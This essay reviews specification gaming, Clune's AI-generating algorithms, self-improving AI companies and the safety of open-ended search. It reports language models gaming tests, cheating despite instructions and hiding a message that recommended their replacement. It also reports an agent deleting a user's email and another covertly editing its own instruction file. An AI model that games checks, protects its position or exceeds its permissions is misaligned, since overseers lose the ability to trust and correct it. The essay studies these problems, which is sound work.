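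Evolution sometimes also produced better solutions than the experimenters had in mind. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici built two-wheeled robots with two light sensors and expected them to steer smoothly toward a lamp, as in a well-known textbook design. Many of the evolved robots spun toward it instead. Spinning looks inefficient, but it worked at high motor speeds, where the textbook design could not correct its course quickly enough. Spinning robots were also less affected by differences between individual robots and less likely to get stuck in corners.

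### Why a filter against surprise would remove discoveries

A rule that rejected every unexpected result would have stopped the falling creatures and the twitching swimmers, but also the step counter, the elbow walk, Hodjat's program and the spinning robots. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) defines surprise as deviation from the expected, much as Lehman and colleagues do, but proposes using it to drive evolution. Under that definition, a cheat and a discovery can be equally surprising, because surprise depends only on the observer's expectations.

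The loss would be greatest in open-ended search, which is meant to find things that nobody specified. Novelty search came from an accident of this kind. Kenneth Stanley was breeding pictures by hand on a website called Picbreeder, starting from one that resembled an alien's face, when the eyes moved down and began to look like the wheels of a car. He soon had a picture of a car that he hadn't planned to make, and the experience led to the idea of searching without an objective.

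A filter needs to detect whether a solution defeats the purpose of the task. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, illustrate the difficulty with two examples. In one, a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. In the other, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, a move that astonished experts and proved pivotal. They place both on a spectrum of unexpected solutions and say there is no objective way to tell the good ones from the bad.

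Hodjat's team could settle the matter because its problem had few enough cases to test them all, but most tasks have too many. A newer approach is to judge each candidate separately. Vesper, a system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), has a second AI agent read the code of each candidate that passes its evaluation. If the agent decides that the code exploits the scoring method without solving the problem, the candidate cannot become a parent. This is at least the right thing to check, and it leaves room for strange but honest solutions. But the result depends on the agent's judgment and on whether anyone has told it what the task is for. An agent that knew only the rules of the nutrient trail might reasonably disagree with Grabowski's team about whether the step counter was a real solution.

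### Krakovna's list and its influence on AI safety

In April 2018, Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, merged several existing collections into a public spreadsheet of specification gaming examples, with a form for submitting more. The list began with 30 entries and had around 60 by April 2020, according to Krakovna and colleagues. A copy stored in April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62, so the list had nearly stopped growing. That copy cites no work later than 2021, and only one entry involves a language model.

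Fourteen of the spreadsheet's 62 entries come from the collection by Lehman and colleagues, including the falling creatures, the deleted answer files and Ofria's organisms. The step counter, the elbow walk and Hodjat's program are missing because the spreadsheet lists only solutions that defeat the designer's intent. That rule is sensible for such a list, but anyone who knows the collection only through the spreadsheet will think worse of surprises than the collection justifies.

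The sources vary in quality. Most entries cite research papers, but one relies on a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backward because it had no rear bumpers, and another on a comment in an online forum. A few entries may not describe exploits. For example, one agent made a key reappear in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, but according to the entry, the game's designers may have intended this.

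The list is persuasive because of its length, since it is much harder to say that the programmer should have closed the loophole when there are sixty examples than when there is one. Krakovna and colleagues also predict from the examples that correct specifications will become more important as algorithms improve, because a better algorithm can find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss. A list of incidents cannot test this prediction, because it does not record how many comparable systems behaved as intended.

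### What controlled measurements add

An experimenter can count uneventful runs by building a task with a known loophole and giving it to a system many times. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner did this with language models in eight settings. In two of them, a model had to write code that passed a set of tests. One test required a wrong answer, so a model that passed every test had gamed the specification.

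Some settings needed a comparison to separate gaming from ordinary behavior. In one, a model acting as an email assistant marked each message as worth reading or not, and one message recommended that the user switch to a better email assistant. The model might hide that message to protect its position, or because it looked like clutter. The researchers therefore also ran a version in which the message recommended replacing a different assistant, used with the chat program Slack. They counted only the difference between the rates at which the model hid the two messages.

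Every leading model that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested exploited its task at least some of the time in most of the settings. They then looked for a cause by comparing four pairs of models. In each pair, the second model was the first after further training, which included reinforcement learning for reasoning. This method rewards a model for reaching correct answers through written steps. The second model exploited its tasks more often in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others.

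Part of this increase may reflect greater skill, because some models without the extra training could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. The researchers also lacked access to the leading models' training data, so they could not tell whether those models had learned specific cheats or a general style of reasoning that leads to cheating. Still, collecting more anecdotes could not have isolated the effect of one kind of training.

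The chance that a task goes wrong in this way is the chance that it contains a usable loophole multiplied by the chance that the system finds and uses it. Experiments that plant a loophole set the first factor to one and measure only the second. Counts on ordinary tasks combine both factors and vary widely. According to *Every Model Cheats* (2026), the evaluation organization METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of runs on its general tasks and in more than 30 percent on research engineering tasks.

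*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with planted loopholes and found that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict its behavior in another. Any single figure for how often AI systems cheat therefore depends mostly on which tasks were chosen.

Measurements can also show how well a fix works. *Every Model Cheats* cites a benchmark of 13 models in which making the test environment harder to exploit reduced cheating by 87.7 percent. Instructions are less reliable. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the particular exploit available in each setting. This reduced cheating in every model except one that rarely cheated to begin with, but did not eliminate it. A vaguer request may have no effect. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a METR test in which a model cheated in 80 percent of attempts, with or without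 the request "Please do not cheat."

Evidence is mixed on the prediction that more capable systems will cheat more. Rogero, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, each with an exception for one company's models, and a third in which they cheated less. Task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement, since a model that can solve a task gains less by cheating on it. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, found that cheating generally declined as models solved more problems, but could not rule out that the cheating had moved to harder tasks.

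## The proposal to let algorithms generate general AI, from 2019

A year after the collection of anecdotes appeared online, Clune (2019), one of its three organizers, proposed using the same kind of search to create general AI, meaning AI at least roughly as smart as humans. In *AI-GAs*, he urged researchers to put much more effort into AI-generating algorithms, which would learn how to produce such a system. He thought this approach would probably succeed before conventional research did, but said he was highly uncertain.

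### Two routes to general AI

Clune calls conventional AI research the manual path. Researchers first look for the components of intelligence, such as ways for a neural network to remember, explore or focus on the relevant part of its input. He lists nearly 60 candidates and calls the list very partial. Researchers then have to combine the right versions into one machine, a step he says they rarely discuss. A component may work well with some components and fail with others, and when dozens of learned parts interact, it is hard to tell which one is causing a problem. The ambitious combinations he cites had about 6 to 13 parts. He compares the full task to the Apollo program, and doubts that a scientific culture of small teams and frequent papers is suited to it.

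An AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) would find both the components of general AI and the way to combine them. It has an inner loop, in which a learner such as a neural network acquires skills, and an outer loop, which changes the learner or its surroundings and keeps the changes that lead to better learning. The outer loop can be extremely wasteful as long as the learners it produces are efficient. Evolution, for example, took billions of years but produced brains that can learn to recognize a new disease from a few cases.

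Clune objects to calling this an evolutionary approach, because the outer loop could use other methods, including the gradient-based training common in machine learning. People would still make some design decisions, such as using neural networks. An AI-GA does not have to be open-ended. It could be designed to pass the Turing test and then stop. An open-ended algorithm, in turn, could produce new music forever without producing general AI.

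### The three pillars

The proposal has three "pillars": learning the architecture of the network, learning the learning algorithm, and generating the environments in which the network learns. Architecture search was the most advanced of the three in 2019. Search programs had designed networks that outperformed the best human designs on CIFAR and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had competed on for years.

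Research on learned learning algorithms had produced two kinds of method. One keeps an ordinary training procedure but searches for starting connection strengths from which a network can quickly learn any of a range of tasks. The other trains a network with memory on many tasks until it can learn a new one through its internal activity alone, without changing its connection strengths. Clune and his colleagues also trained networks in which some neurons control how much others learn. One such system learned 600 tasks in sequence, a severe test of catastrophic forgetting.

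All of these methods need someone to supply the tasks. Clune considered generating tasks the least studied pillar and probably the hardest. Self-play, in which a program practices against itself, provides ever stronger opponents, but the game stays the same, so a program that only plays Go will not learn to write poetry. Scoring environments by how much they raise intelligence would be impractical even if researchers could agree on a measure. Clune borrowed an example from Stanley and Lehman, who imagine breeding bacteria for their performance on IQ tests. Every bacterium would fail, so selection would have no differences in score to act on.

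Clune therefore prefers an open-ended search that keeps inventing environments along with agents that can cope with them. He suggests rewarding an environment if agents from earlier environments learn it faster than untrained agents do, and if they still have something to learn there. The first condition excludes worlds with arbitrary rules, and the second excludes worlds that are too easy. These conditions resemble the learnability and novelty conditions that Hughes and colleagues later used to define open-endedness. Clune offered them as a starting point and did not expect any of his ideas to work without further research.

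The generator also needs a way to describe a wide range of worlds. Clune calls a description system "Darwin Complete" if it can represent any possible learning environment. His group experimented with neural networks that produce training data for other networks, including one that produced images for teaching a student network to read handwritten digits. The student learned to read real digits four times faster from these images than from real examples, although people could not recognize the images as digits. This experiment had a fixed target, so it tested the generator's flexibility but not the open-ended search.

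### POET, a first step toward generated environments

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, described an algorithm that invents obstacle courses while training simulated two-legged robots to cross them. A few numbers describe each course, including the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps and the roughness of the ground. A separate neural network controls the robot on each course, using ten distance sensors and 14 measurements of the robot's own position and movement. At each step of the simulation, the robot's score changes by

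130 × distance moved forward − 5 × change in body angle − 0.00035 × motor effort.

If the robot falls, it loses 100 points and the attempt ends. A course counts as solved if the robot reaches the end with at least 230 points.

POET begins with flat ground and an untrained network. From then on, it trains every network on its own course with a method similar to the one in the Q*bert experiment, using 512 altered copies of the network at each step.

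POET also creates new courses at intervals. A course can become a parent once its robot scores at least 200. The program makes 512 altered copies of the eligible parents, for example by making the gaps 0.4 units wider, and tests copies of the existing networks on these new courses. It discards courses with scores below 50 or above 300 because they are too hard or too easy to be useful. It gives priority to the remaining courses that are least like earlier ones. Up to 20 courses stay active, and new ones replace the oldest.

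In the same paper, one robot scored 309 on flat ground, so under these limits a new course that did not slow it down at all would be too easy. Robots trained from scratch on three of POET's harder courses never scored more than 40, so POET would have rejected those courses if such robots had been the only ones available. The courses became useful once the population had robots that could make some progress on them.

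POET also regularly tests networks from one course on another, and copies one over if it does better than the network already there. In one run, the robot on flat ground had learned to move forward on its knees. POET copied its network to a new course with small stumps, where the robot kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied the improved network back to the flat course. After further training, the upright robot scored 349 there, compared with 309 for the kneeling one. When Wang and colleagues instead gave the kneeling robot 3,000 more rounds of training on flat ground, it never learned to stand.

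Each of the three main runs took about ten days on 256 processor cores. To check whether the invented courses had helped, the researchers tried to reach the same results without them. Robots trained directly on a difficult course learned to walk up to an obstacle and stop. Stopping avoided the 100-point penalty for falling, so it scored better than a failed jump, but the robots never got across. The researchers also trained robots on a sequence of courses that became steadily more like the target, with as much training as POET had used to solve it. This often worked for the easiest targets but not for the harder ones.

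These comparisons favor POET, because every target was a course it had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee success on a course chosen in advance. Their test of transfer is more convincing because it measured POET's coverage of 3,000 randomly sampled courses, with and without copying networks between courses. Copying significantly improved coverage, and without it POET solved no courses in the hardest category, which had stumps at least 1.2 times as high, gaps twice as wide and ground 4.5 times as rough as the standard version of the task. About half of the attempts to replace a network with one from another course succeeded.

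The experiment supports Clune's idea that useful training steps can come from unexpected places, but only in a narrow world. POET could not invent a door or a game of chess, and it would eventually reach the maximum difficulty its numerical settings allowed. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a paper on its successor, says the original still struggled to balance creativity with optimization.

### Learned components and growing computing power

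Clune bases his forecast partly on the history of computer vision. Programmers first tried to write vision systems by hand. They then wrote programs to detect edges and other features, and let machine learning decide how to use them. From about 2012, neural networks learned the features too, and soon outperformed the earlier systems. Clune expects learned methods to replace hand-designed ones in machine learning itself.

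The example supports part of that prediction. People still chose the networks, the training method and the photographs, and they could measure success clearly by counting the images a system classified correctly. An algorithm can replace a hand-designed part when there is a good way to score the replacement. Clune did not yet know how to score generated environments, so the success of learned vision is weaker evidence for that pillar than for the other two.

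His second argument is that AI-GAs can easily make use of more computing power. He cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who observed that simple methods that can use a lot of computing power have tended to do best in the long run. A small team could start on an AI-GA immediately and scale it up as computers improved, whereas the manual path would eventually need a huge project to combine its components.

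The manual path also benefits from faster computers, and Clune concedes that it uses them more efficiently. He says he would be much more confident in AI-GAs if vastly more computing power became available the next day. He also expects manually designed systems to perform better in the near and medium term. The forecast therefore depends on whether computers become powerful enough for AI-GAs before the manual path produces general AI.

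### Evolution as an existence proof

Clune's third argument is that a process of this kind has worked before. Darwinian evolution started with simple replicators and, without any plan for intelligence, eventually produced the human mind. Clune calls a similar approach the only one "that we are certain can work". He is right that it is possible, but we cannot infer from evolution on Earth how much computing the process needs or how much luck was involved.

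Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated the computing power needed to repeat the evolution of nervous systems. They started with insects, the most numerous animals with sizable nervous systems, and assumed that 10¹⁹ insects have about 10⁵ neurons each. They multiplied the result by ten to allow for other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. A very simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. To simulate all of them for a billion years within a single year, a computer would need

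10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³ = 10³⁷ operations per second.

More detailed neuron models raise the figure to about 10⁴⁴. Shulman and Bostrom put the low end of their range at 10³¹, although the most abstract models they mention would lower the estimate only to about 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶ operations per second. At the rate they cite, a tenfold improvement every 6.7 years, a century of progress would multiply that by about 10¹⁵ and barely reach their lowest estimate. A million modern AI chips, at 10¹⁵ each, would still fall short of that estimate by a factor of ten billion.

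An engineer would not have to repeat everything evolution did. Much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and evolution kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might reduce the computing requirement by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but they know of no good way to estimate the savings. Their calculation also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, which Clune's third pillar would require. Clune predicts large savings but has no estimate either.

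The existence proof is also subject to a selection effect. Intelligent beings would look back on a history in which evolution produced intelligence, whether that happened on almost every planet with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. If the odds were that low, an algorithm that copied Earth's evolution would almost certainly fail.

How much this matters depends on an unsettled question about how observers should reason from their own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favor theories in which more observers like them exist. This makes the lucky-planet theory almost impossible to believe, because far more observers would exist if intelligence evolved easily. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected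 from the observers who actually exist. All evolved observers live where intelligence evolved, so their existence does not favor either theory, and they need other evidence.

Some of that evidence comes from other animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants have each evolved good memories and tool use, so these abilities probably do not require extraordinary luck once an animal has a simple nervous system. But neurons evolved only once, and no other surviving species has reached human intelligence.

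The timing of human evolution is further evidence of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. In a model that Shulman and Bostrom take from Brandon Carter and Robin Hanson, a "hard step" is one that would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets that complete n such steps, the chance of having finished by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Humans appeared after roughly four fifths of the time for which Earth is expected to support life. With seven hard steps, about 21 percent of these planets (0.8⁷) would produce intelligence that early. With 50 steps, about 1 in 70,000 would. The model therefore suggests only a few hard steps, and very probably no more than one since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

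Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect does not severely weaken the evolutionary argument for AI, but they doubt that anyone could reduce the computing requirement enough to repeat evolution. Their first conclusion supports Clune's proposal only if the few hard steps came early. The origin of life or of neurons may have required enormous luck, but an engineer who starts with a working computer and a neural network can skip both. The computing requirement is harder to avoid, because an AI-GA has to replace evolution's trial and error with a method that needs much less computation.

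### Language models that judge what is interesting

One way to save computation is to avoid training agents in pointless environments. POET could measure the difference between two courses because it described each one with a few numbers, but the same method cannot be used to judge whether a new game or scientific problem is worth learning. In 2019, Clune asked how to keep an environment generator relevant to the human world and suggested giving it internet access.

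Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Clune used a language model for this purpose in *OMNI* (2023). Their system tracks how quickly an agent improves at each task, so it can avoid tasks that the agent has mastered or cannot learn. Many of the remaining tasks are trivial variations. For example, an agent that can collect one piece of wood may make measurable progress at collecting two, then three. OMNI therefore tells a language model what the agent can already do and asks which tasks would be interesting to learn next. In Crafter, a simple survival game, agents trained on these choices learned more than agents that practiced random tasks or tasks chosen only for fast progress.

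*OMNI-EPIC* (2024), by Maxence Faldor, Zhang, Antoine Cully and Clune, also had the language model create the tasks. The model describes a new task in words, then writes code for a simulated world, a reward and a test of success. A language model compares the proposal with similar tasks in an archive and rejects it if it adds nothing interesting. Otherwise, an agent trains on it, and the result helps guide later proposals. Code can describe any world a computer can simulate, so this approach is much closer to Clune's Darwin Complete ideal than POET was.

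The drawback is that the system no longer starts from simple beginnings, because its judge is a model that people designed and that learned from human writing what people find interesting. The judge and the generated rewards can also have loopholes, like any other fitness function, so an unusual-looking task may pass without teaching anything useful.

Hughes and colleagues argued more broadly for this combination in 2024. They said that a model trained on a fixed set of data is not open-ended, because an observer who studies it for long enough will stop finding anything new in its output. They proposed using large pretrained models to guide a continuing search for new tasks and solutions. Their claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended is easier to defend than Clune's forecast, but it does not support the forecast by itself, because a system that human engineers designed part by part could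 also keep making discoveries and meet their definition of open-endedness.

### The forecast against the record to late 2026

The leading AI models of 2026 came from research programs that people directed. Human researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind most of these models, in 2017. Developers trained the models on huge amounts of text, much of it written by people, and then on tasks that people had largely chosen or designed. Clune described his proposal as a bet on learning in simulated worlds, but so far no AI-GA that started from simple agents in such worlds has produced anything comparable.

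The manual path also turned out to be simpler than Clune feared. The developers of these models trained large networks of a fairly uniform design, and many abilities developed during training, so they did not need to assemble dozens of separately designed modules for planning, vision and language. Language models can also learn a new task from examples in a prompt without any change to their connections, much like the networks with memory that he described under his second pillar.

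Clune had considered this possibility in 2019. If a few simple building blocks proved sufficient, he wrote, the result would look more like an AI-GA than a manual design, so "true unification would validate it". This is a reasonable defense of learning over hand-design, but it makes a forecast about which route will win hard to test, because a victory for simple, human-designed training would count for both. The three pillars provide a stricter test. People still chose most of the architecture, the training algorithm and the environments, so the manual path is ahead by that standard.

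AI has since taken over more of those choices. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with research. Its staff had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they considered most informative, so outside readers cannot fully check the estimate.

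*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested skill at choosing experiments, which is closer to what Clune wanted the outer loop to do. Twenty-four human experts and Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, were given eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model planned experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent carried them out. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, and this measure had been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

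These results arguably support Clune. Machine learning has begun to automate its own methods, as he predicted, and a model that helps design a better successor is part of an algorithm that generates AI, even if people built the first model. Clune also expected the two routes to help each other and said it would often be hard to tell which route a project belonged to.

On another reading, AI is making the manual path more workable. Clune thought that people would struggle to discover all the necessary components and make them work together. AI systems can now do more of that work within projects whose goals people set, without an open-ended search through generated worlds. This reading fits the 2026 evidence better, because METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks and Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the research problems in their test. If AI systems begin to choose the problems as well, the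 case for Clune's reading will be much stronger.

Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI at Stanford University, made a similar point in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, an article in the German magazine *Der Spiegel* (Schlak, 2026). Yang said that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is not good enough at checking its own results. An open-ended algorithm that cannot distinguish good results from bad ones may stall after its first round. Clune told the magazine that solutions exist for all the obstacles and only need refinement. He put the probability of self-improving AI at about 10 percent within two years and 50 percent within five.

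### Recursive Superintelligence

Clune is also trying to build such a system. He co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that was announced publicly on May 13, 2026. According to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026), the founders incorporated it in London, and it had fewer than 30 staff in London and San Francisco. Its chief executive is Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce. Another co-founder, Tim Rocktäschel, is a professor at University College London who previously worked at Google DeepMind.

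Recursive's website restates much of the 2019 argument. The company points to biological and cultural evolution as open-ended processes that produced human intelligence by building on an archive of earlier discoveries. It also repeats the observation that learned methods replace hand-designed ones as computing power and data increase. It concludes that the fastest route to superintelligence is AI that recursively improves itself through open-ended algorithms.

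Clune's original proposal emphasized agents that begin with little ability and learn in generated worlds. The company Recursive instead plans to begin with the science of AI, by creating AI that improves AI, and then apply the same approach to other sciences. Because existing models can already write code and run experiments, the company does not have to repeat the early stages of evolution. Four of its employees had worked with Clune on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code.

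Investors have funded the idea heavily. *Recursive Superintelligence*, a post by GV, one of the two lead investors, gives the company's valuation as $4.65 billion and its first goal as a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs". In July, the company agreed to a $410 million deal for computing services, which Amazon announced in *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI*. These sums reflect confidence in the founders but are not evidence that the method works. The company promises to prioritize safety, and Clune defends his decision to take part in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*.

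The first technical evidence came in June, in Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026). The company's system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment and uses the result to choose what to try next. It follows many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones. Before counting an improvement as real, it checks for reward hacking and for differences that could be due to chance.

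The system set records on three benchmarks. On the first, which allows five minutes to train a small language model on one chip, it reduced the prediction error from 0.9372 to 0.9109 bits per byte. The previous record came from a group of several dozen people and hundreds of AI agents, and Recursive had to remove minor reward hacks from that solution before making the comparison. On the second, it cut the time needed to train a small model to a set standard from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, about 3 percent. On the third, which measures how efficiently programs use AI chips, it raised the average score from 0.699 to 0.754, where 1 is the hardware's estimated limit.

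Amazon said in a press release the following month that its system could "outperform years of human optimization". The records support such a claim for these particular tasks, though one of the gains was small. The company also acknowledges that the models inside its system may already have contained information about public techniques, including some developed for the first benchmark. It chose the tasks partly because they have clear scores, give quick results and are relatively easy to protect from cheating. Those are good reasons for a first test, but using tasks with clear scores removes the difficulty that Clune had considered greatest, deciding what to learn when no one has supplied a score.

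GV writes that the company's system learns to write its own benchmarks. The June results do not test this claim, because people chose all three benchmarks and the system worked toward a set objective on each. In *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, a talk with the same title as the company's post, Socher (2026) similarly distinguished truly self-improving research systems from short optimization runs such as those on the first benchmark.

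Like Recursive, Sakana AI, which took part in the Core War experiments, is pursuing this idea. *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* announces the company's laboratory for recursive self-improvement and also cites biological evolution as a model. Sakana AI wants AI to redesign the process people now use to develop it.

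## The dispute over whether open-ended search can be made safe, from 2019

In his 2019 paper proposing AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs), Clune also warned that they would be more dangerous than the conventional route to general AI. An AI-GA is by definition an attempt to start a runaway process that produces something more intelligent than its makers. It might do little of interest for years, then advance rapidly once someone added the last missing component, and the scientist responsible might find out only afterward. Clune thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected to see signs of progress first, but he did not rule out a sudden jump.

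He contrasted this with ordinary AI projects, writing that no amount of computing would make a program that recognizes images, plays Go or generates text suddenly become sentient. Nobody has shown that language models are sentient, but training on text led to the most general AI systems of 2026, so a narrow-looking task did not guarantee a narrow result.

Clune also expected the values of such an AI to be harder to control. A researcher who copied the competition of natural evolution might get an AI that is violent, jealous or deceptive, because those traits help it survive in its simulated world. Some people would use competition despite this risk if it were the fastest method, or if they merely believed it was. There is some evidence that competition can produce such traits, since parasites and cheaters evolved in Tierra although Ray had not planned them, but predicting a hostile general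 AI from this is an extrapolation.

Engineers who build a system piece by piece also tend to understand it better than those who find it through search. Clune conceded that existing neural networks were already so opaque that the difference might not matter. He worried more that researchers might need years to work out how a mind produced by search functions, when they would need that knowledge as soon as the first powerful ones appeared.

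Clune's last concern was for the agents. Animals suffered enormously during the evolution that led to humans, and a simulation of that process might repeat the suffering if software can feel pain. He asked whether researchers should ban such algorithms and left the question open. He also acknowledged that very intelligent people disagreed with his decision to publish the idea.

### The tensions between control and creativity

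A year later, Ecoffet and colleagues turned these worries into a research agenda. They asked whether researchers can constrain an open-ended search enough to make its products safe without losing the creativity that makes it useful.

Part of the difficulty is that the designer has only indirect influence, like a regulator who sets the rules of an economy. Attempts to steer natural ecosystems this way have often gone wrong. An effort to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without reducing the problem they were meant to reduce. Breeding has a better record. People turned wolves into dogs, and breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations.

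The breeders kept choosing the parents, whereas nobody controlled the toads after their release. These examples therefore favor continued selection over choosing starting conditions carefully, as long as breeders can observe the trait they want. Ofria could observe his organisms' replication rates only by testing them, and he ended up with organisms that stalled during the test.

Agents that can learn also acquire drives of their own. Evolution selected for reproduction, and humans ended up with hunger and sexual desire, which usually helped them reproduce. Hunger was useful when food was scarce, but in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does. Likewise, an agent that behaved well in the world where it evolved could get bad results by following the same drives elsewhere.

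Ecoffet and colleagues do not think every such departure is bad. Much AI safety research tries to keep an AI fixed on the right goal, for fear of cases like the imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up the whole planet to do so. Humans, however, have outgrown what evolution selected for. They use birth control and pursue love, justice and creative work, and nearly everything of moral worth in their lives comes from having outgrown it. The designer of an open-ended search might want its agents to do the same.

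But humans approve of that outcome by human standards. Birth control is a failure by the standard of evolution, and an AI that moved beyond the incentives its makers gave it might be a failure by theirs. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that safety may depend on whether such agents would come to share human values, which they think is more likely if there are objective moral truths for a rational agent to discover.

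Free exchange of ideas can speed progress but also spread dangerous knowledge. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies that both want a particular technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including better ways to make weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what they study and share, which greatly slows progress. POET roughly illustrates how restriction can hinder progress, since it failed on the hardest courses when it could not copy networks between courses.

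A search would be easier to control if it tended to end in the same place each time. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that human-level intelligence would probably not appear if evolution ran again, but the evidence from living things is mixed. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest testing directly in software whether a search's results repeat, by running it for a while, copying it, and continuing each copy with different random numbers to see how far the results diverge.

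Some discoveries may be too dangerous to make even once, but a program normally learns that a robot controller wrecks the robot by running that controller. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark based on the MAP-Elites grid. The program would receive one list of cells to fill with good solutions and another list of cells in which it must never find any. This is hard because offspring can land far from their parent's cell, so breeding only from acceptable candidates does not keep offspring out of the forbidden cells.

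An inventive search also produces systems that are harder to understand. Researchers design their analytical tools for particular kinds of neural network. If a search invents a new kind, they could be as unable to explain it as neuroscientists still are to explain the brain. People could inspect and select candidates themselves, but this is slow and expensive. A model trained to predict human preferences could do more of the selecting, but the search could exploit the model's scores as it can other automatic scores.

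In the near term, Ecoffet and colleagues expect most problems to come from agents that work in simulation but fail in the real world. As an easy test for this, they suggest changing some physical constants in POET's simulation and checking whether its robots can still cross their courses. They ran none of the experiments they propose, and they say they offer few confident recommendations. Their argument that open-ended search is especially hard to control relies mostly on analogies with biology and human institutions.

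### A difference of difficulty or of kind

Rohin Shah, who summarized the paper in *Alignment Newsletter #115*, was glad that people were studying the problem but doubted that it was new. He expected the necessary work to look much like the work on general AI built with deep reinforcement learning, and saw "differences in difficulty, not differences in what problems qualitatively need to be solved".

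The evidence partly supports him. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents discovered box surfing while training on a fixed reward, so unexpected behavior does not require open-ended search. Human feedback and safe exploration, both on the 2020 agenda, were already topics in ordinary AI safety research.

In practice, though, a difference in difficulty can determine whether a method works. Testing a finished model takes a limited amount of work. If the system keeps changing, someone has to repeat the tests, and each new ability may need a test that nobody has written. One reader of the newsletter was inclined to agree with Shah but wondered whether open-ended search had any distinctive features.

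### Safety that has to be renewed

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) mainly argues that most safety methods assume a fairly stable system with a fixed goal, and that open-ended systems lack both that stability and a fixed goal. The 2025 version argued that open-ended systems pose special problems of prediction, alignment and control. The 2026 version, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, adds incidents involving recent AI agents.

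They derive unpredictability from the novelty condition in the definition by Hughes and colleagues. That inference is valid, but the condition does not imply danger, since a system that composed ever stranger music could meet the definition and harm nobody. The learnability condition even helps an overseer, because someone who keeps watching gets better at predicting any given artifact. This supports the call for oversight that keeps learning, but the condition sets no minimum rate of improvement, so a harmful artifact may arrive before the overseer has learned enough to predict it.

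Sheth and colleagues also try to define how a safety certificate can expire. Let h(A) be the harm that artifact A would cause, and let M_t be what the observer has learned by time t. The observer's estimate of the risk is

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t],

and an artifact counts as acceptably safe if this is no more than some threshold ε. Certification fails if one future artifact, A′, passes but a later one, A\*, does not:

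R_t(A′) ≤ ε and R_t(A\*) > ε.

The formula captures only part of the idea behind it, because it uses the observer's knowledge at time t for both artifacts and so describes a danger that the observer already expects. An artifact that looks harmless at time t but turns out to be harmful is worse. To cover that case, the formula would have to compare the estimate for A\* with the harm that A\* actually causes.

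The other main concern is drift from the original goals. Sheth and colleagues define it the same way, but with a measure of misalignment instead of harm, and say that it does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. As evidence, they cite reported incidents, mostly involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that people let act on their behalf. In one case, the agent's working memory filled up, it lost an instruction to ask for confirmation before acting, and it began deleting the user's email. The user could not stop it remotely. In another, it scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to the file that guided its behavior, and nobody noticed for two weeks.

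Sheth and colleagues call these events precursors because fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use. The email case has little to do with novelty, since an agent with one fixed task could lose an instruction in the same way. The self-editing is closer to what they fear, but their source for it is a web post about setting agents' permissions. The incidents are some evidence that people can lose track of long-running agents, but the claim that open-endedness makes this worse still rests on argument.

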